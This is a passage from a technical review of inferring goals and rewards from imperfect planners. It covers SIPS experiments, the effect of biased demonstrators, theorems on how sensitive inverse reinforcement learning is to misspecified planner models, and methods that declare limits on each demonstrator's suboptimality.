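The table covers the demonstrators that planned with limited search. Each cell gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first at the three-quarter point, and the average computation time per step in seconds.

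| Domain | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, paths known in advance | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 79%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block Words | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

SIPS clearly outperformed ordinary Bayesian IRL outside Taxi, mostly because Bayesian IRL could not solve the larger problems. In the maze game and Intrusion Detection, Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing. Plan recognition was more accurate than SIPS in every domain, but it took up to 30 times as much computation per step. The running times are only roughly comparable because the researchers ran Bayesian IRL in a different programming language on a different computer. SIPS also visited fewer states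 in the maze game, about 2,100 compared with 6,150 for plan recognition and 250,000 for Bayesian IRL.

A method can rank the true goal first with little confidence in it. Halfway through the Taxi problems, plan recognition ranked the true goal first every time but gave it an average probability of 0.35, barely more than the one third that a guess would give. SIPS tends to settle on a goal earlier. A quarter of the way through the maze problems, it ranked the true goal first 75% of the time, compared with 40% for the version of Bayesian IRL that was given the paths. It did not improve after that, probably because the researchers turned rejuvenation off for these tests, so SIPS could not recover a goal it had dropped.

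These figures provide little evidence about irreversible failure, because it cannot happen in most of the domains. The evidence that SIPS handles a wasted key comes from a few mazes that the researchers designed to test this.

### Too little search, or bad guidance

The player wasted a key because the search stopped too soon and the heuristic ignored doors. Either weakness alone would have been harmless. For example, with a heuristic that counted doors and keys, the player could have found the storeroom in a few expansions.

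Budget and heuristic correspond roughly to effort and skill, and people who lack one need different help from people who lack the other. Someone who stopped too soon needs more time, or a reminder to think before using the key. More time may do very little for someone with a poor heuristic. Suppose there are three moves at each step and the heuristic gives no guidance. A budget of 38 covers nearly all sequences of up to three moves, and a budget a hundred times larger covers all sequences of up to seven. That is still too small to reliably find a ten-move solution, which a search with a perfect heuristic would find in ten expansions. A hint such as "count the doors first" would help this person more than an extra hour of thinking.

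A helper who has inferred the right goal still needs to know which kind of help to give. Giving the person more time should reduce mistakes caused by a small computation budget, but not those caused by a consistently misleading heuristic. Repeated mistakes also help distinguish the two causes. Budgets vary from one plan to the next, so a player with a good heuristic will sometimes solve a maze and sometimes fail, while a player who ignores doors will make the same mistake in maze after maze.

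SIPS does not make this diagnosis itself. The analyst chooses the heuristic and the distribution of budgets beforehand, and SIPS only guesses the individual plans. Researchers later fitted budgets to records of chess and driving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead tested what happens when the analyst chooses wrongly:

| Domain | Demonstrator | Observer assumes | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
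| Maze game | average budget 8 | average budget 8 | 73% |
| Maze game | average budget 8 | average budget 38 | 53% |
| Maze game | average budget 38 | average budget 8 | 77% |
| Block Words | average budget 8 | average budget 38 | 70% |
| Block Words | average budget 38 | average budget 8 | 83% |
| Block Words | good heuristic | crude heuristic | 33% |
| Block Words | crude heuristic | crude heuristic | 37% |

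The crude heuristic in Block Words counts how many conditions of the goal are still unmet, and the good one estimates how much work it will take to meet them. When the observer correctly assumed the good heuristic and an average budget of 38, the true word ranked first between 77% and 87% of the time in different comparisons, so differences of ten points may be chance.

Assuming too large a budget did some harm, at least in the maze, while assuming too small a budget did no visible harm. Assuming a worse heuristic than the demonstrator really had did far more damage, reducing accuracy to 33%, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last row shows that a demonstrator with a poor heuristic behaves so erratically that even an observer with the right model learns little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether observers need a good model of other people's heuristics. In Block Words,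 at least, having one seems to matter more than getting the budget right.

### The reviewers' doubts

Most of those robustness tests exist because the conference's reviewers asked for them. The NeurIPS reviews of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020) were favourable about the idea but sceptical about the model of rationality. One reviewer complained that the negative binomial distribution had a suitable shape but no justification, and did not understand what the $r$ "failures" represented. The same reviewer suspected that the noisy A\* could enter endless loops, and wanted an established bounded variant instead. Another saw no reason to think the model covered other limits, such as keeping only a few candidate positions in memory.

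The main criticism was that the evaluation was circular, because the researchers had generated imperfect behaviour from their model and then inferred goals with the same model. One reviewer compared this to generating data from a statistical distribution, fitting that distribution, and concluding that it is the right one for data in general. Three of the four reviewers wrote that the new tests had at least partly met their concerns, though one still wanted more domains and more people.

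The budget distribution is hard to defend as a description of how people think. In the model, the chance of stopping does not depend on how the search is going, so the demonstrator is as likely to stop just before finding the gem as after reaching a dead end. People probably stop when they have found something good enough, as Simon suggested. The tests suggest that the exact distribution of budgets hardly matters for inferring the goal, but it would matter for measuring how much people think.

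The new tests included 150 action sequences from five people pursuing goals the researchers had assigned. SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze game and 73% in Block Words. This is the paper's only test on real people with known goals, and the results are encouraging. But SIPS scored 80% in both domains for demonstrators that planned optimally, so the five people may have made few planning mistakes. The researchers say they recorded each sequence once the person had reached the goal, which suggests that the data contained no wasted keys.

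### Confused goals and slips

Alanqary and colleagues kept the replanning agent and added two other sources of error. At every step, the agent's goal has a small probability of being corrupted into a similar one, or of being restored if it is already corrupted. Someone trying to spell "pear" may for a while try to spell "paer". The agent also has a small probability of taking an action it didn't plan. The observer uses SIPS to infer the original goal, allowing for all three kinds of mistake.

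Alanqary and colleagues tested the model against human judgement in two experiments. For each, they designed 16 animations, some showing optimal behaviour and others particular kinds of mistake. The animations paused at intervals, and viewers picked the goal or goals they thought most likely. Viewers earned more money the more probability they gave to the true goal. The analysis covered 18 people for the maze game and 27 for Block Words. The researchers then chose the settings of each model that best matched the viewers' average judgements.

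The full model's correlation with those judgements was 0.87 in the maze game and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than any simpler model's. In a workshop version of the work, Alanqary and colleagues fitted the settings separately to each animation, which raised the correlations only to 0.88 and 0.89. The best-fitting observer therefore needs to be about equally forgiving across animations.

Two animations show where the Boltzmann model fails. In one, the player uses up a key on the first of two doors to the red gem. Viewers recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, although they knew that the player could no longer reach it. The full model did the same, while the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one. In the other, the player stacks blocks to spell "paer". Viewers and the full model inferred "pear", but the Boltzmann model gave "reap" a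 higher probability because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model did not always fit best. For slips in the maze game, models with only action noise fitted slightly better. In Block Words, the full model also did slightly worse for slips and bad plans, and the Boltzmann model did well even on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these mistakes took only one or two moves to undo, so random slips could explain them. A replanning model is worth its extra computation mainly when mistakes last many moves or cannot be undone.

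Viewers did not need to work out what mistake an agent had made to infer its goal. When asked afterwards, they said that something had gone wrong in 81% of the maze animations with a mistake and 70% of those in Block Words, but they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had found similar agreement in a pilot study with ten maze episodes, where SIPS had a correlation of 0.89 with average human judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. The study was very small, with eight judges according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

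High correlations of this kind show that a model infers goals the way people do, but not that the inferences are true. The player in the animations was scripted, and its "true" goal was the one the designers had in mind when they wrote the mistake. The animations are good evidence that viewers understand a wasted key, but not that real players who open that door usually want the red gem. An observer can test that only with demonstrators whose goals are known, like the five people in the robustness test. Agreement with people may be enough for a robot that has to anticipate what bystanders will think, but it is not enough for one that has to give people what they want.

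### Later work keeps the inference and drops the budget

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies planning-based inference to a much larger set of possible goals. The aim is for a robot to learn a household task from one to three demonstrations and perform it with new objects in a new layout. The robot infers a short computer program that describes the intent, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright in order of size. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, proposes candidate programs. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been if each program were the real intent, and the language model uses the scores to revise its proposals.

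Inferring preferences from a demonstration depends largely on comparing it with the alternatives. A detour is evidence that the demonstrator wanted to visit somewhere only if a more direct route was available. Similarly, keeping a mug upright is evidence that the demonstrator wanted it upright only if most efficient ways of moving the mug would have tipped it.

The demonstrator in this method has no search budget. Zandonati and colleagues use Boltzmann noise twice, once for the choice of strategy and once for the movements that carry it out. They compare strategies by how well they go across many sampled attempts, not by their best attempt. Suppose one strategy costs 1 but works in only 1% of attempts, and another costs 2 and always works. With an inverse temperature of 1, the first has an effective cost of $1+\log100\approx5.6$, so the modelled demonstrator will probably choose the second.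 This is a sensible way to model caution, but it does not represent someone who failed to think far enough ahead. The scoring also gives zero probability to any program that the demonstration does not satisfy. If a player wasted the only key, the method would therefore rule out the red gem as the goal, so it lacks SIPS's distinguishing ability to infer a goal from a failed attempt.

The method works well for successful demonstrations. On a set of two-dimensional sorting tasks with three demonstrations, the inferred program produced the right behaviour in new scenes 59% of the time, compared with 22% when the language model worked without the planner's scores. On tasks with conditions and counting, the figures were 24% and 14%. With a real robot arm, the method recovered the intent in three of four tasks from a single demonstration. Planned behaviour in new scenes was right 42% of the time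 after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the scores, the figure after three demonstrations fell to 10%. Four tasks are too few for precise estimates, but the gap between 57% and 10% is large.

Cognitive scientists have built on SIPS in a similar way. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) includes an algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Agent Modeling*, that infers goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together, using the cost of the shortest path to each goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models people who learn about the world by watching others, and describes the person being watched with a Boltzmann rule over estimated plan costs.

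*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies when it is worth watching someone else instead of searching for yourself. Players look for a treasure chest behind a barrier and do not know which of several wizards has the amulet that opens it. They lose 1 point for each step they spend watching another character, 3 for each step they walk and 5 for asking a wizard. The model infers what the other character wants and knows, predicts how soon its movements will reveal which wizard has the amulet, and watches only if that would lose fewer points than searching. Across four experiments with 298 people after exclusions, the model's predictions of how long people would watch had an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. Versions that lacked either the inference about goals or the weighing of points scored at most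 0.21. Ying and colleagues fixed the model's settings in advance instead of fitting them to the players, which makes the result more convincing than a fitted correlation of the same size.

Their program uses a particle filter derived from SIPS, but models the character as a nearly optimal planner with Boltzmann noise. The game has so few possible goals and beliefs that the program can give each combination its own particle and needs no random plans. Assuming nearly optimal planning suits this game because the expert characters did take the best route, and the novices lacked only the knowledge of which wizard to ask.

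## From 2021: how far the inferred reward goes wrong when the demonstrator is modelled wrongly

Outside a game like this one, an analyst rarely knows how close people's planning is to optimal. From 2021, researchers studied how badly a wrong model of the planner distorts the inferred reward, and whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in that reward.

### What a short-sighted choice can reveal

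Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that people who plan imperfectly are often easier to learn from than perfect planners. In their example, a driver who plans well merges in the same way whether they prefer a high speed or a low one. A short-sighted driver reveals the preference, because one who likes speed starts to pass on the right to make quick progress, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in lane.

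Suppose a commuter at a station can buy a coffee or a newspaper. The coffee queue is slow, so buying coffee means missing a train that is worth 10 to her. The newspaper is worth 3 and the coffee is worth either 1 or 5. If she thinks ahead to the train, she buys the newspaper in both cases, because the newspaper and the train are together worth 13, and an observer learns nothing about her taste for coffee. If she looks only one step ahead, she buys the coffee when it is worth 5 and the newspaper when it is worth 1, so an observer can infer the coffee's value from one purchase.

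This works only if the observer knows how she plans. If he considers both kinds of planning equally likely, and both values of the coffee equally likely, seeing whether she buys it gives him about 0.31 bits of information about its value on average, compared with 1 bit if he knows that she looks one step ahead. If he is sure that she considered the train and she buys the coffee, he will conclude that the coffee is worth more than 13 to her.

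Short-sightedness can also hide a preference, as it did for the walker who couldn't look ahead as far as café B. Whether it reveals or hides a preference depends on which outcomes the agent can foresee.

Chan and colleagues tested a range of biases by altering parts of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Some simulated demonstrators chose partly at random, misjudged probabilities, perceived gains and losses unevenly, or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. Others were short-sighted because they had a low discount factor, planned only $h$ steps ahead, or discounted hyperbolically. The observer always knew the bias and its exact strength.

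The main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer used Bayes' rule to infer the reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour. Its performance was measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true reward, so lower is better. After 30 steps, every bias except the uneven perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with an optimal demonstrator. Optimism gave the lowest loss, followed by treating all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise with $\beta=10$. Results in a more structured grid world were similar.

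This comparison favours the biases somewhat, since each could be tuned to its best strength while the optimal demonstrator had only one version. Many settings of the biases made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. In these environments the reward depended only on the state a demonstrator was leaving, so a demonstrator with a planning depth of one saw no difference between its two actions and revealed nothing about the reward. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some cases optimal behaviour carries no information about the reward while some biased behaviour carries as much as possible. The proof shows that the effect is real, but not how often people's actual limits produce it.

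Chan and colleagues also report that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. An observer with the wrong model can become confident in a falsehood, whereas updating on the right model is never worse than keeping the prior on average. Una assumed that the walker could see any distance. If a short-sighted walker who preferred B had gone to A twice, she would have given a probability of only 0.012 to the walker preferring B. Her log loss would have been 4.4, compared with 0.69 if she had kept her original even odds.

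An approximate model of the demonstrator may be enough to avoid this. Chan and colleagues found evidence that an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed random noise. The evidence comes from simulations and is not a guarantee, but it suggests that knowing a person looks only a few steps ahead could help even when the exact number is unknown.

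### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate looked for guarantees. In Skalse and Abate's 2023 framework, the analyst assumes a planner $f$, while the demonstrator really uses a planner $g$ and has the reward $R^*$. With unlimited data, the analyst settles on some reward $\hat R$ that explains the behaviour exactly:

$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*).$$

The assumed planner $f$ is robust to $g$ if every $\hat R$ that the analyst could reach in this way is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that the same holds when $f$ is the right model, and that $f$ can produce any behaviour that $g$ produces.

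Whether two rewards count as equivalent depends on the purpose. A helper who can carry out any plan may only need a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, but a helper who might have to settle for second best needs a reward that ranks all policies in the same order. If someone values three holidays at 3, 2 and 1, an inferred reward of 3, 1 and 2 identifies the best holiday but ranks the other two in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change: multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping (which the climber example used), and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

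Maximum causal entropy, one of the three standard planners studied, is related to the maximum entropy method. It describes a demonstrator who gets a bonus for keeping present and future choices random.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any pattern of mistakes in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent | wrong temperature |
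| Maximum causal entropy | wrong weight on randomness, and others with no simple description | wrong weight on randomness |

An analyst who assumes optimality infers a reward under which the observed actions are optimal, including any mistakes. With the Boltzmann model, the analyst can always find a reward that reproduces the observed frequencies, and the most frequent action in each state is the best one under that reward. If that action is also best under the true reward, the inferred optimal policies are correct, whatever the pattern of mistakes. This holds for the person who draws three samples and keeps the best, even though their error rate doesn't fall as the stakes rise. It also holds when the temperature varies from state to state, although the inferred reward may then rank other policies wrongly.

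A wrong temperature changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so every comparison between policies stays as it was.

A demonstrator with limited computation passes the Boltzmann test if they still pick the best action more often than any other, and their bad planning then does not harm the inference. They fail when the limit makes a worse action the most frequent one, as when the short-sighted walker kept going to café A. Those are the cases in which analysts need a model of the limit.

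### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

None of the models, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to states. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising because analysts often choose that number fairly arbitrarily.

For example, suppose that going to X gives someone a reward of 1, going to Y gives 0, and both rewards are immediate, with none afterwards. The person's discount factor is 0.91, but the analyst assumes 0.90. Because there are no later rewards to discount, the true reward function fits the person's behaviour under either discount factor. Now consider a second reward function that also adds 900 for arriving at X and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Under the analyst's discount factor, this addition is worth $900-0.9\times1{,}000=0$, so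 no amount of data could lead the analyst to reject it. Under the person's own discount factor, it is worth $900-0.91\times1{,}000=-10$, which makes X 9 worse than Y instead of 1 better, so anyone who used this reward function with the correct discount factor would wrongly send the person to Y.

A slightly wrong belief about the dynamics causes the same problem. A reward function might add 1,000 when a coin lands heads and subtract 1,000 when it lands tails. Someone who thinks the coin is fair expects these to cancel out, but if heads comes up 49% of the time, they lower the reward by 20 on average.

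In their first paper, Skalse and Abate guessed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a similar ranking of policies. They could not check this, because their definition treated rewards as either equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced that definition with a distance between rewards. They removed the parts of each reward function that make no difference to the ranking of policies, scaled what was left to the same size, and halved the distance between the results. Two rewards are 0 apart if they rank all policies alike and 1 apart if they rank them in exactly opposite orders.

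The guess turned out to be wrong in the worst case. If the analyst's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, no analyst can guarantee an error below 0.5, a level at which Skalse and Abate say two rewards have almost nothing to do with each other. The example with X and Y suggests why closeness does not help. If the analyst had assumed 0.909 instead of 0.90, adding 9,090 on arrival and subtracting 10,000 on departure would have had the same effect. The theorem applies to every planner whose behaviour is unaffected by potential shaping, and it holds whichever discount factor is used to compare the rewards. A matching theorem applies when the analyst is wrong about the dynamics.

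Another of their theorems covers demonstrators who behave almost as the analyst expects. If a planner's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, some nearly opposite rewards produce nearly identical policies. For example, someone with $\beta=2$ who values A at 0.001 more than B picks A 50.05% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.95% of the time. A tiny error in the model could lead an analyst to confuse the two. The distance between rewards ignores scale, so it counts this as the worst possible error, even though neither person would lose more than 0.001 if a helper mistook one for the other.

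The theorem about nearly identical policies also applies to a Boltzmann planner with any fixed planning depth, since its behaviour also changes smoothly with the reward. The theorem about discount factors doesn't apply to planners of limited depth, because potential shaping changes what they do. It may not apply to hyperbolic discounters either. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for them.

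### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They describe the reward by a few parameters $\theta$, and their analyst picks the value that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's true action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the inferred reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

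The first result is negative. When actions can take any value in a continuous range, someone who knows the recorded data can always construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring numbers near 0 if $\theta$ is near 0 and numbers near 1 if $\theta$ is near 1. The only recorded choice is 1, so the analyst infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But the true $\theta$ is near 0, and in a tiny interval around the recorded number, this person's probability density is a billion times higher than the assumed model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the person's true behaviour hardly differs from the assumed model.

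This demonstrator is contrived. The recorded choice has the highest density, but it lies in an interval so narrow that the person would almost never pick a number there. Hong and colleagues point out that the construction depends on placing the bias exactly where the data happen to be.

Their positive result rules out such demonstrators with a condition called strong log-concavity. Consider the logarithm of the probability of any action as a function of $\theta$. The condition requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c>0$, for both the true and the assumed planner. If there is also a single best-fitting reward, then

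$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac2c\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. With $c=1$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Halving the typical error means reducing the divergence to a quarter.

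The bound depends heavily on the constant $c$. For a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta=2$ and two options, where the unknown $\theta$ is the difference in their values, the curvature is 1 near $\theta=0$. At $\theta=3$ it is about 0.01, because the person already picks the better option almost every time and a slightly larger difference would hardly change their choices. If $\theta$ could be anywhere between $-3$ and 3, the bound allows a squared error of 200 times the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 then permits a typical error of 2, which is a third of the whole range.

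Hong and colleagues describe the condition as natural because someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. They also give a simple exception, a nine-square grid where going up is the best move if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The curve for "up" then has two peaks, and an analyst could choose the wrong one.

They derive a further bound for short-sightedness, by which they mean a low discount factor. The divergence between the two planners is at most

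$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

The bound on the divergence is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier is very large for people who care about the future. The paper's grid worlds have five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the demonstrator's discount factor were 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of 500, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The reassurance therefore has to come mostly from the experiments.

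### Grid worlds, a lunar lander and ten people

In the grid worlds, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3, past squares of lava, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The analyst knew everything except the value of the goal, and considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others had a discount factor that was too low and settled for the waypoint. In all three maps, small divergences produced small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergences grew.

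Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The analyst had to infer where the pad was by watching simulated demonstrators who either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways or had only partly learned to play.

The human test used recordings of ten people playing and a single program trained to imitate all of them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The analyst's model of the demonstrator mixed this program with a near-optimal player. As the program's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a slightly wrong model led to a disastrous inference.

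The test is reassuring about one naturally occurring bias, but it has limits. The demonstrator was the imitation program, not the people, and the only unknown was a single position. Mixing in more and more of the demonstrator's own policy also guarantees that the model ends up correct, whereas a researcher improving a theory of human planning doesn't know the right answer in advance and might fix one error while adding another.

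### How both conclusions can be true

Most of the disagreement comes from which rewards each pair of theorems allows. Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors needs rewards like the one that gives 900 on arrival and $-1{,}000$ on departure. Hong and colleagues' experiments exclude such rewards, because the analyst already knows the form of the reward and has to infer only one number. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits best, which sets aside the ambiguity that the other theorems use. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples. For example, if only one transition gives a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

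The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, but Skalse and Abate object that it can be large between a reward and its double, which express the same preferences, and tiny between a very small reward and its exact opposite. Skalse and Abate study what could go wrong for some reward, while Hong and colleagues bound the average error over datasets for the true reward. Hong and colleagues warn that an analyst who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophic result without knowing it.

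A wrong planning depth falls between the two theories, and it can be worse than a wrong discount factor. Suppose a climber is four steps below a summit, each step costs her 1, and only the summit's value $w$ is unknown. If her discount factor is 0.91, the climb is worthwhile if $w$ exceeds 4.63. An analyst who assumes 0.90 puts that threshold at 4.72. When only one number is unknown, a small error in the discount factor does little harm, as Hong and colleagues would expect.

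Now suppose that she doesn't discount but looks only three steps ahead, while the analyst assumes four. She sees only effort and goes home. The analyst concludes that $w$ is below 4, when it could be 1,000. A one-step error in the assumed depth can cause an error this large even when the reward is restricted to one number.

This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' bound, because a small error in depth can cause a large error in predicted behaviour. If $w$ is 1,000, the analyst's model predicts with near certainty that she will climb. Their condition also fails here, because the summit's value has no effect on what she does while it is out of her sight, so the curve is flat. Observing her from closer starting points as well would help, since the proof only needs the record as a whole to be informative about $w$. An analyst could also treat the depth or the discount factor as unknown and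 infer it along with the reward.

### Saying only how far from optimal someone may be

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes inferring rewards without a model of the planner. For each demonstrator $k$, the analyst sets a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much worse than optimal that person's behaviour may be, for whatever reason, and keeps every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits.

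Take two options, A and B, whose rewards add up to 1, and let $x$ be the reward for A. One person picks A 70% of the time. If the analyst assumes this person loses at most 0.3 per choice on average, $x$ can be anything from 0.29 to 1. A second person picks A 95% of the time, with a limit of 0.05, so $x$ can be anything from 0.47 to 1. Only values from 0.47 to 1 fit both people, so the analyst can nearly rule out that B is better.

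The same calculation works for long sequences of actions, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less according to the discount factor. A reward $R$ fits if there are numbers $v(s)$ such that

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[v(s_0)]-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)R(s,a)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

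$$v(s)\ge R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for every }s,a.$$

The second line forces $v$ to be at least the value of acting optimally from each state. The first line then limits the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrator's. Both constraints are linear in $R$ and $v$, so standard linear programming can search the set. The paper scales the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all states and actions.

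Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but not grow. It is sure to shrink if the new demonstrator visits new combinations of state and action and has a strict enough limit. This sufficient condition is hard to meet. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations and the newcomer spends 10% of their time on new ones, the newcomer's limit has to be below 0.001 to meet it.

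The paper proves two bounds on how wrong the remaining rewards can be, measured by how far the truly optimal behaviour could fall short under the worst reward left in the set. The first bound holds for any weighted mixture of the demonstrators. The shortfall is at most the total difference between the mixture's time shares and the optimal policy's, plus the mixture's average limit. If the total difference is 0.1 and the average limit is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.15.

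The second bound can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, it requires a demonstrator whose constraint exposes the error and whose declared limit is close to their real shortfall. Many people who are each good at one thing can therefore be enough, but only if the analyst knows quite accurately how far each of them falls short overall.

### Outvoting the one good demonstrator

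The paper also proves that two common alternatives can produce large errors on data where the first bound is arbitrarily small. The first is maximum entropy inference with a fixed inverse temperature for each declared limit. Suppose A is the better option, one good demonstrator picks it 99% of the time, and ten bad demonstrators always pick B. The analyst gives the good demonstrator an inverse temperature of 4 and the bad ones 1. The single reward that makes all eleven records most probable then puts B at least 0.5 above A. With a limit of 0.01 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others, no reward that fits the records puts B more than about 0.01 above A.

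The analyst misspecified the bad demonstrators by treating them as people who weakly favour the better option, when they always take the worse one. Setting their inverse temperature to zero would have removed their influence, but the proof requires a positive value.

The second alternative infers rewards from rankings of demonstrations. In the proof, one demonstrator always takes the best of three actions and two others mostly take the second best. All three rank above a fourth who takes the worst, but the rankings don't compare the first with the other two. The ranking method assigns all the reward to the second-best action, because this best explains the two rankings that involve it. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the other method is given the information that the first demonstrator is perfect.

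In the first experiment, agents crossed a 20-by-20 grid containing 20 portals, which could shorten the route. Agents ignored the portals they didn't know about and otherwise moved optimally. The researchers gave every demonstrator a limit of 0.1. Many rewards fitted, including one that is equal everywhere, so they selected the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. These are the average shortfalls of the optimal policy under the inferred reward, over 20 maps:

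| What the demonstrators knew | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knew one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knew one different portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because no single demonstrator performed well. Together, the demonstrators showed that every portal was useful, but the maximum entropy method learned almost nothing from this because most of its data showed agents walking past portals.

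The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that needed one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then checked whether the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With declared limits, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% the researchers give for a constant reward. But writing "unknown" makes a demonstrator's mistakes easy to recognise, unlike those of a person who confidently picks the wrong tool. The demonstrators in both experiments lacked knowledge, and none had a limited capacity to plan.

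### A limit that is too strict

All the recovery guarantees assume that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. If B is worthless to the person who picks A 70% of the time, then $x=1$ and they lose 0.3 per choice. If the analyst declares a limit of 0.1, only rewards from $x=0.43$ to $x=0.67$ fit. This range excludes the true reward, and the analyst concludes that the person values A at most about twice as much as B. The analyst has no sign of the mistake, because plenty of rewards still fit. A limit of 1 would have avoided the mistake, but only by allowing every reward.

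The limit is hardest to choose for the people this method might seem to suit. The climber who can't see the summit loses $w-4$ by going home, before any rescaling of the rewards. The analyst has to allow for a loss that large to keep the true reward in the set, and so must already know roughly what the summit is worth to the climber. The loss also changes with the problem. Someone with a small search budget may be almost optimal in an easy maze and far from optimal in a hard one, so a limit learned from the easy maze could exclude the true reward in the hard one.

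The paper acknowledges that the limits may be unknown, and suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That is reasonable where someone can check the results, as with arithmetic. When the aim is to find out what a person wants, the analyst has no correct answers to check against, and Shah and colleagues' experiment showed that better predictions of behaviour can't substitute for them. Both experiments in the paper that proposed declared limits used 0.1 throughout, so they did not measure how quickly the results deteriorate when the limit is wrong.

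## From 2023: when the planning horizon itself is unknown

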